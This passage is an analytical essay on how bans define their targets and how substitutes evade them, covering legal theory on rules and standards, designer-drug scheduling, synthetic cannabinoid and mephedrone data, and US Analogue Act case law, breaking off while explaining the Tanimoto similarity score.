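# Substitutes for banned things: controlled-substance analogues, self-built firearms and AI thresholds

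## How a ban says what it bans

A means-based ban forbids people to make, sell or have a thing, whether or not it has yet hurt anyone. Laws against heroin, nerve gas and machine guns work this way. Some newer rules for artificial intelligence (AI) use the same method, restricting exports of certain computer chips or putting duties on the developers of models above a certain size. Every such law has to describe its target, and the description never quite matches the danger that worried the legislature. People who want what the banned thing gave them therefore look for a substitute that does the same job but falls outside the description. A chemist changes a few atoms of a banned drug, a gun-parts company sells a frame that is a few drilled holes short of being a firearm in law, and a chip designer keeps a processor just under a performance limit.

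Lawmakers usually respond to substitutes by broadening the wording of the ban. This sometimes closes the gap, but the broader wording also tends to cover people who were doing nothing dangerous, or to leave them unable to tell whether it covers them.

### Why ban a thing before it does harm

Most laws about harm apply only after someone has caused or attempted it. A driver who injures someone pays damages, for example, and a thief goes to prison. This works if the prospect of paying or going to prison restrains people in advance. It works badly for nerve gas, because one release can kill far more people than any culprit could ever compensate, and an attacker who is willing to die has little to fear from a court. A ban on possession lets police act before anyone is dead, and they can show that a man had a vial in his kitchen much more easily than they can show what he meant to do with it.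 But the ban falls on every holder, including the researcher or collector who would never have harmed anybody, because the legislature is acting on a mere probability. Roughly, a ban is worthwhile when the probability of harm times its size exceeds the value of the lawful uses it prevents plus the cost of enforcing it. Nobody can calculate this precisely for most drugs, let alone for AI models, but it's a fair account of why nerve gas is banned and kitchen knives mostly aren't.

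### Six ways to describe the target

Legislatures have six main ways to write the description.

- *List.* The law names each forbidden item, as the American drug schedules name heroin.
- *Class definition* (also called a generic definition). The law describes a pattern and forbids everything built to it, for instance a core molecule together with every version of it that carries certain stated changes.
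- *Similarity.* An analogue clause treats an unlisted item as listed if it is close enough to a listed one; the American clause for drugs asks whether the two are "substantially similar".
- *Threshold.* The law applies above a measured quantity, such as the number of arithmetic operations that went into training an AI model.
- *Effect.* The law defines the item by what it does: a British act of 2016 covers substances that act on the mind, whatever their chemical structure.
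- *Purpose.* The law looks to the use for which someone holds or makes the item, so that under the international treaty on chemical weapons the same toxic chemical can be a weapon in one person's hands and an industrial supply in another's.

These methods differ in what an inspector has to find out. For a listed drug, a laboratory identifies the molecule and someone checks it against the list. A threshold requires a measurement, which sometimes only the regulated company can make. Showing an effect may require an experiment, which is difficult when the effect is on human minds and the compound is new. Similarity requires a judgment on which competent chemists can disagree. Testing chemicals can't show what they are for, so evidence of purpose has to come from the holder's records, equipment and conduct. Real statutes combine these methods, for example by adding an analogue clause to a list.

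### Two sets that never quite coincide

Call D the set of dangerous items, meaning those the legislature would want to forbid if it could examine each one, and call B the set that the words of the ban cover. Ideally D and B would be the same set. Most laws are both under-inclusive, meaning that B leaves out some items in D, and over-inclusive, meaning that B contains some items outside D.

The legal philosopher Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, has a homely example in a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Suppose the owner's aim is to keep out animals that would disturb the diners. The rule then sorts animals like this (the goldfish is an addition to Schauer's cast):

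| | Covered by the words (in B) | Not covered (outside B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Would disturb diners (in D)** | A snarling dog | A bear, a pig |
| **Would not (outside D)** | A well-behaved guide dog | A goldfish in a bowl |

Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek had already set out the idea of judging a legal category against its purpose in a 1949 article on equal treatment under the American constitution, which Farrell (1987) summarises in *Equality, Classifications, and Irrelevant Characteristics*. They wrote that to define a class is to pick a trait, and everyone who has the trait is in the class. Whether the members belong together depends on what the class is for. People who speak Russian are alike for the purpose of assigning students to language courses, but probably not to mathematics courses. Tussman and tenBroek considered a classification reasonable if it included everyone who was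 similarly situated with respect to the law's purpose. Farrell notes that American courts have never required so close a fit. For an ordinary law they require only a rational relation between the category and a permissible aim, which leaves legislatures free to use fairly crude categories.

Farrell also warns that a good fit between B and D doesn't show that the aim is justified. In 1955 Virginia's highest court upheld a ban on interracial marriage, reasoning that if preserving "racial integrity" was a lawful goal, sorting people by race was an obvious way to pursue it. B matched D perfectly, but D was indefensible. Few later disputes over bans are as stark, but D is always somebody's judgment. People who seem to be arguing about the wording of B in a drug ban or an AI rule are often arguing about what belongs in D.

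Legislatures write B in terms of a proxy, an easily measured feature that stands in for the danger they care about. Schauer's example is the minimum driving age. The aim is to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but licensing offices can't measure responsibility, so the law uses age sixteen. Some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some forty-year-olds shouldn't drive, but the law keeps the age limit because a birth certificate is easy to check. Similarly, a drug's chemical name is a proxy for its harmfulness, and the amount of computation used to develop an AI model is a proxy for what the model can do.

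Schauer argues that a rule exists only so far as officials treat its wording as a reason in its own right, even where following it works against the rule's purpose. He calls this entrenchment. An official who consulted the purpose every time would be using the rule as a rule of thumb. A waiter who treats the ban on dogs as a rule doesn't use it to exclude a bear, though he can see that the bear is a worse dinner companion than any dog. Substitution depends on entrenchment, because if the waiter threw out every disruptive animal, a diner would gain nothing by leaving the dog at home and bringing a pig.

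Over-inclusion is also much easier to fix on the spot than under-inclusion. Letting the guide dog in narrows the rule, and hardly anyone minds. An official who extends the rule to bears forbids something its words allowed, and Schauer observes that this looks like a larger assertion of power. Whoever wrote the rule may also have left bears out deliberately. Schauer cautions that the asymmetry depends on a view about which mistakes by officials are worse. In criminal law, though, that view is close to settled, since courts are very reluctant to punish people for conduct that no statute covered at the time. A prosecutor can therefore drop a case against a harmless holder, but usually can't bring one against the seller of a dangerous thing that the list left out. Closing that gap generally requires the legislature or an agency to change the words.

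Substitution is a move from an item in B to an item that is in D but outside B. Someone who gives up heroin for coffee also leaves B, but ends up outside D as well, which is the result the law is meant to produce. The number of dangerous items a ban misses matters rather little. A ban that covers 99 dangerous items out of 100 may achieve almost nothing if the last one is nearly as good as the rest and easy to get.

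Sometimes a rule stops fitting its purpose even though nobody is evading it. Schauer borrows the term "open texture" for the fact that even a rule that suits its purpose perfectly can meet a case its writers could not have imagined. Inventions create such cases. If a new method lets developers build a powerful AI model with a tenth of the computation, a threshold written for the old method will miss dangerous models, even if every developer tries to honour its spirit. Lawmakers can, in principle, outlaw evasion, but they will still have to change the threshold as methods improve.

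### Rules, standards and who pays for the detail

Lawyers call a speed limit of 55 miles an hour a rule and an instruction to drive safely a standard. Schauer explains the difference through the police officer's job. An officer enforcing the speed limit finds out how fast the car was going but has no say over what speed is unlawful. An officer told only to "ensure safe driving" has to decide that too.

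*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the costs of the two kinds of law. Kaplow distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. A legislature fills in a rule before people act, while a judge or agency fills in a standard afterwards, when deciding a case about past conduct. Rules usually cost more to write, because the legislature has to find out in advance which speeds are dangerous on which roads, or which chemicals harm people. Standards cost more to use, because each person has to guess how a court will judge a plan, or pay a lawyer to guess, and then the court has to work it out as well.

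Writing happens once and use happens over and over, so frequency decides which is cheaper. Let a rule cost R to write and r each time someone applies it, and let a standard cost S to write and s each time. After n uses the rule has cost R + nr and the standard S + ns. The rule is cheaper once

n > (R − S) / (s − r).

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a rule costs $1,000,000 to write and $1,000 per use, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $10,000 per use. The break-even point is 900,000 / 9,000, or 100 uses, after which the rule is cheaper. Driving is common enough to pass any such number quickly, so speed limits make sense. Rare and peculiar conduct may never reach it, so a legislature does better to write a general standard for it and let courts decide cases as they arise.

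Rules aren't necessarily cruder than standards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when someone supplies those distinctions. A drug schedule with hundreds of entries, for example, is a very detailed rule. A legislature can therefore reduce both of its errors without giving up rules, provided it is willing to do the extra work and knows enough to write the detail.

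Lists, class definitions and thresholds are rules in this sense, while similarity and purpose tests are closer to standards. An effect-based definition is a rule if the law fixes the laboratory test beforehand, and closer to a standard if a court must hear experts. Some writers find this two-way division too simple. Parchomovsky and Stein, who call it a "virtual axiom" of legal thought, propose a further type, the "catalog", which lists specific items. *Flashback to the Federal Analog Act of 1986* (Kau, 2008) describes the American analogue clause as a mixture of rules and standards, which seems right because the court applies a loose comparison to a precise list.

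### People move once they know where the line is

The break-even calculation assumes that people act the same way whatever the law says, though Kaplow himself does not. One of his main arguments for rules is that people follow a law better when they can easily find out what it requires. But that knowledge also helps people who want to know exactly how far they can safely go.

Suppose someone has been buying or selling a banned item. Let g be the gain from carrying on and e the expected penalty (its size times the chance of getting caught). Let h be the gain from the nearest unlisted substitute and c the money and trouble it takes to find it and switch. Carrying on is worth g − e, switching is worth h − c, and quitting is worth zero. People choose whichever is worth most. The ban is meant to make them quit, which they will do only if g − e and h − c are both negative. A harsher penalty lowers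 g − e but doesn't change h − c. So where a good substitute is easy to get, tougher sentences for the listed item mostly drive people to the unlisted one, which isn't necessarily safer. Where substitutes are poor or hard to get, a plain list may work well for decades.

Switching to substitutes also changes the comparison of costs, which depends on how many cases each version of the wording covers before people switch. If the trade in the invented example shifts after every 40 cases, a legislature that had to spend the full million dollars each time would do better with the standard, even if thousands of cases arose over the years. If an amendment costs less than $360,000, the rule is cheaper again, because 40 cases cost $400,000 under the standard and $40,000 plus the amendment under the rule. Adding a name to an existing list is often fairly cheap, which is an argument for lists. But these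 figures leave out the harm people suffer between the switch and the amendment, which could outweigh all of them if the item is dangerous enough.

American tax law shows the same pattern. For years Congress and the Treasury responded to each abusive tax shelter with a new rule aimed at it, and inventive taxpayers worked around the wording of each rule. The government then tried standards as well, which generally deny a tax benefit to a transaction if the taxpayer entered it solely for tax reasons. This kind of purpose test is attractive because rearranging the details doesn't help if the reason for rearranging them is what the law forbids.

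A fuzzy line deters substitution because people can't tell how close to the banned thing is too close. The same uncertainty may lead a pharmaceutical chemist to abandon an honest project, a kind of over-inclusion that never shows up in court records. Over time the line gets clearer in places, as sellers learn a little more about where it runs from each published decision. Criminal law also limits how fuzzy the line can be from the start, because American courts can strike down a statute for vagueness, meaning that it fails to tell people what it forbids. The similarity test for drugs has faced that objection ever since Congress wrote it.

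## How designer drugs stay ahead of a list

When Congress added the similarity test in 1986, the American drug list was already sixteen years old. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, of which Schedule I is the strictest. The Congressional Research Service's *Synthetic Drugs*, a briefing for legislators, explains that the Attorney General adds substances to Schedule I through the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), in consultation with the health department. The substance must have a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States, and no accepted safety even under a doctor's supervision. Officials weigh eight factors, including the known effects of the drug, how long and how widely people have abused it, and whether it causes dependence. These requirements are reasonable for a decision that can send people to prison and make research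 harder. But the evidence takes time to collect, and there may be hardly any for a compound that nobody was taking last year.

Congress therefore gave the Attorney General a quicker route, usually called emergency scheduling, for avoiding "imminent hazards to public safety". It requires officials to consider only three of the eight factors: the history and current pattern of abuse, its scope and significance, and the risk to public health. The order lasts two years, and the Attorney General can extend it by a third. Before July 2012 it lasted one year with a possible six-month extension, and the ordinary procedure could take the full eighteen months. The DEA put the stimulant BZP on Schedule I temporarily in September 2002 and made the listing permanent in March 2004, just as the eighteen months ran out. Between 2002 and early 2016 it used the emergency power on 37 substances, all of them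 synthetic. Britain created a similar temporary order in November 2011. Additions to its permanent list had to wait for evidence of harm, according to *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026).

### Changing the molecule and keeping the shop

Synthetic cannabinoids are lab-made compounds that imitate THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis. University and company researchers made the early ones to study the brain and look for painkillers. John Huffman, a chemist at Clemson University, made JWH-018, which can be ten times as strong as THC. He later compared using such compounds to Russian roulette. Drug producers could start from compounds that researchers had already described.

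These molecules are also easy to vary. *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid-type new psychoactive substance, CH-PIACA, in seized material* describes how chemists divide them into four connected parts (a head, a linker, a core and a tail). Replacing one part with something similar produces a compound with a different chemical name that may act on the same receptor in the brain. UR-144 and XLR11, two cannabinoids that the DEA eventually listed together, differ by a single fluorine atom, but a list that names only UR-144 does not include XLR11.

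Producers sprayed synthetic cannabinoids on dried herbs, and petrol stations, convenience stores and websites sold the packets as "herbal incense" under names like Spice and K2. They sold stimulants as "bath salts" or "plant food". Many packets were labelled "not for human consumption" because the American analogue clause covers only substances intended for human consumption. American laboratories found JWH-018 in 76% of the 2,423 herbal products they tested and reported to the DEA in 2010, according to *The Spicy Story of Cannabimimetic Indoles*. In Europe, monitors found 170 online shops selling new drugs in 2010 and 693 in 2012, according to *New psychoactive substances* (Evans-Brown, Gallegos and colleagues, 2022).

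When a drug's listing takes effect, a shop can order a different chemical from its supplier, often in China, and sell it in the same sort of packet. Its customers may never know that the chemical has changed.

### The choice in figures

A numerical example makes the earlier comparison between carrying on, switching and quitting easier to follow. Let V be what the banned drug is worth to a user and E the expected penalty (these were g and e before). The substitute gives a share q of V, less c for the trouble of finding and adopting it. Suppose V = 100, E = 110, q = 0.8 and c = 20. All four figures are invented, and real drug users, especially addicted ones, don't make decisions by calculating like this.

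| Choice | Calculation | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the banned drug | 100 − 110 | −10 |
| Quit | | 0 |
| Switch to an unlisted substitute | 0.8 × 100 − 20 | 60 |

This user switches to the substitute, though he would quit if it didn't exist. Switching is better for him than carrying on whenever E is above 40, so any increase the legislature makes beyond 40 has no further effect on him.

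Now suppose the substitute also carries some legal risk, with an expected penalty that is a share t of the listed drug's. Switching is then worth 60 − 110t, which falls to zero when t is 60/110, or about 55%. Prosecution under the analogue clause can create this kind of risk, but the user quits only if t is above that level. Harsher sentences now matter too. If E doubles to 220 and the substitute's penalty rises in proportion, the break-even share drops to about 27%.

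People also differ in how much they want the drug. With the other figures unchanged and no legal risk on the substitute, someone with a V below 25 quits, because 80% of a small pleasure isn't worth the trouble of switching. Someone with a V above 450 keeps using the banned drug, because the substitute's lower quality outweighs the penalty. Everyone in between switches. So one ban can make casual users quit and most regular users switch, while a committed group keeps using the banned drug.

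In the economics of law enforcement, avoidance is whatever offenders spend to escape punishment, such as the price of a radar detector. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) argued that a government can spend less on police by raising penalties, since a small chance of a heavy fine deters about as well as a large chance of a light one. Arun Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) showed that the highest possible fine is not always best. If offenders can pay to reduce their chance of getting caught, a higher fine leads them to pay more, and society gains nothing from that spending. Buying an unlisted drug is an extreme form of avoidance, because for the price c the user escapes the listed drug's penalty altogether. Unlike hiding the evidence, which leaves the harm unchanged, switching to a substitute may make the user safer or put them in much more danger.

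### The race between listing and replacement

Suppose officials need L months to list a new product, counting from the day it goes on sale, and producers need s months after that to bring out the next one. Each round lasts L + s months, and for L of them shops have an unlisted product to sell. The share of the time is

L / (L + s).

If L is 12 months and s is 2, the share is 12/14, or 86%. If an emergency power cuts L to 3, the share is still 3/5, or 60%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how little faster listing can do against quick producers. To get the share down to 20% while s is 2, officials would have to list each product within about two weeks. Only the ratio of L to s matters, so doubling the producers' delay achieves as much as halving the officials'. The formula assumes that producers wait for the ban before they start on a replacement. If they already have one ready,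 s is zero and something unlisted is always on sale.

Measurements of L are available from Swedish hospitals. *Drug trends and harm related to new psychoactive substances (NPS) in Sweden* (Helander, Bäckberg and Beck, 2020) describes a project that tested samples from poisoned patients whose doctors suspected a new or unknown drug. Between January 2010 and February 2016 it enrolled 2,626 cases and found 159 novel or uncommon substances. Three quarters of these were unlisted in Sweden when they first appeared in a patient, and most disappeared once the government listed them. The delay between first detection and listing ranged from two months to about eight years, with a median of about a year and a mean of 1.6 years. The long-run share depends on the mean, so with L at 19 months and s at 2, the formula gives about 90%. The true L must have been longer, because the measured delay began only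 when somebody was already in hospital.

Part of that delay comes from identifying the new drug. Laboratory instruments can detect an unfamiliar compound, but scientists usually can't confirm its identity without a reference standard, a reliable sample to compare it with, and for a new drug nobody may have made one. GAO's *Street Drug Analysis* (2026), a report by the audit office of the American Congress, calls identification "a race against time" and gives the example of xylazine, a veterinary tranquilliser that dealers mix with fentanyl. A research centre issued a public alert in October 2020, and the White House drug office declared the mixture an emerging threat thirty months later, in April 2023. By mid-2024 some eastern states were reporting deaths associated with another tranquilliser, medetomidine, which may be taking xylazine's place.

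Machine learning may shorten this first step. Since 2018 chemists have trained neural networks on molecules written as strings of characters, according to *Critical review on in silico methods for structural annotation of chemicals*. The network learns which strings are likely and can then generate new ones. In *A deep generative model enables automated structure elucidation of novel psychoactive substances* (2021), Michael Skinnider and colleagues trained such a model on known designer drugs and had it generate millions of candidates. These included more than 90% of 196 drugs that reached the market after the training data ended. The model can also help a laboratory identify an unknown compound from little more than its mass. Its most probable candidate was the right structure about half the time, and its ten most probable included the right one in 86% of cases.

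The result suggests that producers' next moves are fairly predictable, at least as a group, but that doesn't mean a government could list every new drug in advance. There are millions of candidates, most of which nobody will ever make, and many are probably useless as drugs. American law also makes such a list reactive by design, because even in an emergency listing officials must consider a drug's history and current pattern of abuse, and a drug that nobody has taken has neither.

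### Generations of cannabinoids

The DEA has issued a series of emergency orders to control synthetic cannabinoids as new ones appeared. The first, in March 2011, covered JWH-018 and four others. From May 2013 to February 2016, the agency added more about once a year: UR-144, XLR11 and AKB48 in May 2013, four compounds in February 2014, three in January 2015 and one in February 2016. *"Spice"-related deaths in and around Munich, Germany* reports that producers introduced at least eight close relatives in Germany within three years of the first synthetic cannabinoids.

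British coroners' records show the replacement more directly. Rock and colleagues counted every opioid, stimulant and cannabinoid that laboratories had found in the bodies of people whose deaths coroners reported to a national programme between 2007 and 2022. These are the yearly detections of four successive synthetic cannabinoids:

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
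| 5F-ADB | 37 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5F-MDMB-PICA | 0 | 1 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| MDMB-4en-PINACA | 0 | 0 | 11 | 41 | 23 | 7 |
| ADB-BUTINACA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |

China, where most of these drugs probably came from, listed 5F-ADB in 2018, and it almost vanished from British deaths the next year. But detections of all synthetic cannabinoids were 87 in 2018 and 112 in 2021, so listing one compound did little to reduce the total. Detections collapsed in 2022, after China banned a whole class of compounds. Rock and colleagues ran no statistical tests, because the British, Chinese and United Nations controls came too close together to separate their effects, and they treat the link with Chinese law as an association. A detection also doesn't prove that the drug caused the death. Still, the order in which the compounds appeared and disappeared is hard to explain without substitution.

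Some evidence suggests that the replacements are becoming more harmful. In *Toxicity of synthetic cannabinoids is increasing along with the regulatory measures taken*, Couceiro, Luzio and colleagues (2021) argue that newer generations of these drugs are more toxic, and connect this to producers' efforts to stay outside the controls. Rock and colleagues give a British example from another drug family. After the government controlled ketamine in 2006, sellers marketed methoxetamine as a legal alternative, and it was stronger and longer-lasting. Producers choosing among unlisted molecules have no particular reason to choose a safe one, and potent compounds are cheaper to post.

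The number of new drugs reported in Europe each year has fallen from its peak and levelled off. National laboratories report each new substance to an early warning system that the European Union has run since 1997. They reported 14 in 2007, a peak of 101 in 2014, and 52 in 2021. By then the total was 884, of which the EU itself had banned only 27, though member states had banned many more. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA, 2026) counted 50 first reports in 2025 and now monitors 1,050 substances. Its *European Drug Report 2026* attributes the flow partly to a "reactive replacement strategy", by which producers respond to controls by switching to newer drugs and different starting chemicals. These figures count kinds of drug, so they don't measure the size of the market.

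### Mephedrone, and whether total harm fell

Mephedrone is a good case for examining whether substitutes make up for everything a ban removes. This stimulant became popular in Britain in 2009, when people could buy it legally online and the cocaine and ecstasy on sale were of poor quality. The government banned it on 16 April 2010, with up to five years in prison for possession and fourteen for supply.

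The first reports from users were discouraging. Adam Winstock and two colleagues titled their 2010 letter to *The Lancet* "Mephedrone: still available, and twice the price". Online shops appeared to keep selling similar compounds, unlabelled and under new brand names, according to *New non-randomised model to assess the prevalence of discriminating behaviour*, so people who thought they were buying a legal product might have been getting a banned one. Critics had warned that underground dealers would also cut the drug with toxic fillers. Immediately after the ban, sellers brought out new variants and a new family of stimulants, the aminoindanes, according to *Synthetic Aminoindanes*. One of the first of these, MDAI, was detected only three times in the coroners' data. It may have been less dangerous, or users may not have liked it much.

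Over a longer period, the share of 16- to 24-year-olds using mephedrone fell from 4.4% in 2010/11 to 0.5% in 2017. *An observational study on the sub-acute effects of mephedrone on mood* attributes this "possibly partly" to the ban. That caution seems right, because the comparison starts in the year of the ban and includes no country where the drug stayed legal. Deaths followed a different course, with the drug found in 46 in 2010, 25 in 2011 and 34 in 2015, then in only 7 in 2016, after China had listed it in October 2015. In London and the south-east, men who have sex with men accounted for 68% of the deaths in 2015, according to figures cited in *Mephedrone and Its Metabolites*. A ban that discouraged casual users and left a smaller, heavily committed group would produce roughly this pattern.

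Some also argue that the ban did harm by sending people back to cocaine. Cocaine detections in the coroners' data fell from 422 in 2008 to 232 in 2010, as mephedrone spread, then climbed to 502 by 2015 and 1,779 by 2022. Drug Science, a British group that campaigns for drug law reform, links mephedrone's legal period to more than 300 fewer deaths from cocaine and amphetamine, but admits that nobody ran a controlled trial. Rock and colleagues make a related point about Britain's wider ban of 2016, after which stimulant users seem to have gone back to cocaine. Both explanations are plausible, but neither fits the timing very well. Poor-quality cocaine in 2009 could have both reduced deaths and made mephedrone attractive, and detections had already more than doubled between 2010 and 2015, before the wider ban.

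Some controls clearly reduced the total harm from new drugs, without others fully replacing them. In Edinburgh, trading standards officers removed all such drugs from local shops in October 2015. *New drug controls and reduced hospital presentations due to novel psychoactive substances* reports that over the next twelve months, hospital presentations involving these drugs fell by 64.3% and admissions by 83.7%. It estimates that the removal and an earlier drug control together prevented 557 admissions in 2016 (95% confidence interval 327 to 934). The study compares one city before and after the removal, and it would not have counted a patient who had switched to heroin. Still, removing all the drugs together made every substitute harder to get, which raises c in the model, whereas listing one compound does not.

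Calls to American poison centres about "bath salts" fell in a similar way after the DEA listed mephedrone and two related stimulants in October 2011, declining every year until at least 2015. Calls about synthetic cannabinoids dropped in 2012 and 2013 and then rose again, although the DEA had used the same emergency power against them. The Congressional Research Service doesn't explain the difference. Cannabinoid producers may have had many more good replacements to draw on, which would have made s short and q high for them.

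## The American analogue clause and its test of similarity

In October 1986 Congress gave prosecutors a way to charge the seller of a new molecule without waiting for the DEA to list it. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, which lawyers call the Analogue Act, added a definition and an instruction to the existing drug law. The definition leaves out drugs that are already on a schedule and medicines that regulators have approved. Any other substance is a "controlled substance analogue" if:

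1. its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II;
2. its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug; or
3. a particular person represents it as having such an effect, or intends it to have one.

Under the instruction, courts must treat an analogue as a Schedule I drug "to the extent intended for human consumption".

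The word "or", read literally, means that a substance has to meet only one of the three parts. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. McCray and Criminal Sentences for Fentanyl Analogue Offenses* still paraphrases the definition with an "or" between structure and effect. Under the literal reading, concentrated caffeine might be an analogue because it is a strong stimulant, and so might baking soda sold as cocaine. Most courts have instead required part 1 together with either part 2 or part 3. In *USA v. Galecki*, the appeals judge Collins (2023) cites rulings to this effect from five federal appeals courts. The Justice Department accepted the courts' reading when a case reached the Supreme Court in 2015, so the justices have never had to decide the point.

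The condition about human consumption exempts industrial uses. Factories use 1,4-butanediol as a solvent, for example, but it is also an intoxicant that the body turns into GHB, a listed depressant. A plastics company can buy it because the company doesn't intend anyone to consume it. Sellers of designer drugs tried to use the same condition by labelling their products "not for human consumption", and some added a statement that the product contained no analogues of various named drugs. But the condition depends on what the seller actually intends, and jurors can disbelieve the label.

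### The first rulings

A criminal statute is void for vagueness if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it prohibits, or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors can enforce it arbitrarily. Defendants usually challenge a statute "as applied", meaning only as it covers their own conduct. A challenge to the whole statute is much harder to win. In some cases the Supreme Court has said that such a challenge should succeed only if the statute is vague in all its applications, as the Congressional Research Service explains in another report.

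An as-applied challenge to the Analogue Act succeeded in Colorado in 1992. In *United States v. Forbes*, prosecutors claimed that the drug AET was an analogue of two listed hallucinogens, DMT and DET. Chemists who gave evidence disagreed about whether the structures were similar and about how to compare them. The trial court concluded that a defendant couldn't work out in advance whether selling AET was a crime if reputable scientists differed even on the method. The ruling covered only AET and did not bind other courts.

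In their 2024 *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to hear the Galecki case, the defence lawyers Felman, Yanes and Breslow say the other early cases were mostly easier because they involved drugs that members of Congress had mentioned while considering the bill, or drugs that the body converts into a listed one.

In *United States v. Roberts* (2004), the appeals court in New York considered 1,4-butanediol, which the body converts into GHB, a listed drug. The two molecules differ by only two atoms, and the government argued that such similar structural diagrams should be enough to establish similar structure. The court declined to make that a general rule, because in another case a change of one or two atoms might radically change a drug's "relevant characteristics". It upheld the charge because the diagrams closely matched and the body also converted one drug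 into the other. This was sensible about chemistry, but it made a question about structure depend partly on what the substance does.

### What the seller has to know

Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts" to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. Prosecutors charged him with distributing controlled-substance analogues. At trial he asked the judge to tell the jurors that they could convict only if he knew that his products had the chemical structure and effects of an analogue. The judge told them it was enough that he had knowingly sold something with effects like those of a controlled drug and had intended people to consume it. The jury convicted him on all nine counts.

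The Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment in June 2015 and sent the case back for that court to decide whether the faulty instruction had mattered. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion in *McFadden v. United States*, which FindLaw reproduces, allows prosecutors to prove knowledge in two ways. They can show that the seller knew his substance was controlled, whether by the schedules or through the Analogue Act, even if he didn't know what it was. One example is a courier who knows that his white powder is some illegal drug. Or they can show that the seller knew which substance he had, including the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. Thomas compares this seller to someone who knows he has heroin but not that heroin is on a schedule. Ignorance of the law is normally no defence for either of them.

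Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result but doubted the second way of proving knowledge. He pointed out that dextromethorphan and hydrocodone are both cough suppressants and both used recreationally, but only hydrocodone is a controlled substance. Someone can know which drug he has without knowing its legal status, and Roberts thought that this could be a defence. A person who receives stolen goods has a defence if he didn't know they were stolen, but not if he didn't know that receiving them was a crime. Roberts added that the Court hadn't needed to settle the matter, so its remarks shouldn't control later cases. His doubt seems stronger for analogues than for hydrocodone, because anyone can look up hydrocodone on the schedules, while analogues are by definition not listed.

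Five months later, Gorsuch (2015), in *United States of America v. Iqbal Makkar*, applied the new requirement to two men who ran a convenience store in a small Oklahoma town. When questions arose about the incense they sold, the men asked state officers to test it and offered to stop selling it until the results came in. Federal prosecutors charged them anyway, and the trial judge kept the offer from the jury. The prosecutors produced no evidence that either man knew anything about the incense's chemistry. Instead, they obtained an instruction that if the men knew the incense had effects like marijuana's, jurors could infer that they also knew its structure was like that of JWH-018.

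Gorsuch held that this inference was a plain logical error. Tylenol and aspirin both relieve headaches, but most scientists don't put them in the same chemical group. The DEA itself had stated in published guidance that JWH-018 and the active compounds in cannabis have similar effects but unrelated structures. The prosecutors' version was worse still, because they compared effects with one drug and structure with another. The appeals court reversed the convictions. It also held that the jury should have heard about the offer to have the incense tested, because a man who already knew his product was an analogue would have had little reason to invite the police to analyse it.

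### Potpourri at ninety times the price

Benjamin Galecki and Charles Burton Ritchie were much less sympathetic defendants. Their company, Zencense, employed about 140 people by the middle of 2012 and sold herbal "potpourri" sprayed with the cannabinoid XLR-11, in varieties such as "Headhunter". Managers insisted that staff call the varieties "aromas" and forbade "flavours", which might suggest that somebody would inhale or swallow them. The sales script required callers to ask each shop whether it sold pipes, and to drop it from the list if it didn't. The product cost about $7.50 a gram wholesale, more than 90 times what a real potpourri company charged. The company kept secret storage units so it could keep selling after a raid.

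Zencense had also changed its ingredient as one compound after another went onto the schedules. A sales employee testified that the company was "staying one step ahead of legality". Agents raided the Nevada warehouse in July 2012, but the DEA didn't list XLR-11 until May 2013, so the case depended on XLR-11 being an analogue of JWH-018. The jury agreed that it was, and the judge sentenced each man to 20 years, the minimum for running a continuing criminal enterprise.

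Collins, writing for the appeals court, used the company's precautions against it. Sellers had borrowed the wording on the labels from the statute for protection, but the labels and the rules about vocabulary were evidence that the defendants were concealing something. A jury may treat concealment as one sign that a seller knew his product was controlled.

Collins started from the dictionary, under which two chemicals are substantially similar in structure if they share, for the most part, the same atoms in the same arrangement. He then borrowed a test from the *Roberts* decision for the differences. It is enough to show that the two molecules have a significant core in common and that the remaining differences don't materially change the drug's relevant characteristics, though there may be other ways to prove similarity. The government's chemist, Gregory Endres, had testified that the cores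 were identical and that neither adding a fluorine atom nor replacing one ring system with another was a significant change. A pharmacologist testified that the changes had, if anything, strengthened the drug.

Felman and colleagues object that this test makes the structure requirement almost empty. The core here is built on an indole, a group of atoms common in medicinal chemistry. If any shared core is enough, and the effect decides whether the differences count, then part 1 of the definition adds little to part 2, which repeats in a new form the error that Gorsuch found in *Makkar*. The government's lawyers, Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano, reply in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that Collins still required a shared arrangement of atoms and that the Galecki jury received no instruction like the one in *Makkar*. They have the stronger argument on the facts, since XLR-11 shares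 with JWH-018 the indole, the link beside it and nearly all of the tail. But the wording of the general test leaves a court free to call almost any common group a "core".

### Putting a number on similarity

According to the petition, the experts on both sides of the Galecki trial agreed that there was no objective standard for similarity. Endres said that he applied his own criteria and accepted that chemists who disagreed with him were being reasonable. The defence's expert, Gregory Dudley, also called the judgment subjective, but testified that whatever the phrase meant, the scientific consensus was that XLR-11 fell outside it. A retired DEA chemist testified that he had told the agency the same while he worked there. The prosecutor then told the jurors that the comparison was for them to make. A forensic chemist's report that Felman and colleagues attach to the petition describes a group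 of independent scientists who tried to write a common method for identifying analogues but disbanded without agreeing on the criteria.

Chemists do have numerical measures of similarity, and they use them constantly to search databases of molecules. The most familiar is the Tanimoto score. A program checks each molecule for a long set of features, such as particular rings or short chains of atoms, and then divides the number of features the two molecules share by the number that at least one of them has:

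score = shared / (features of A + features of B − shared).

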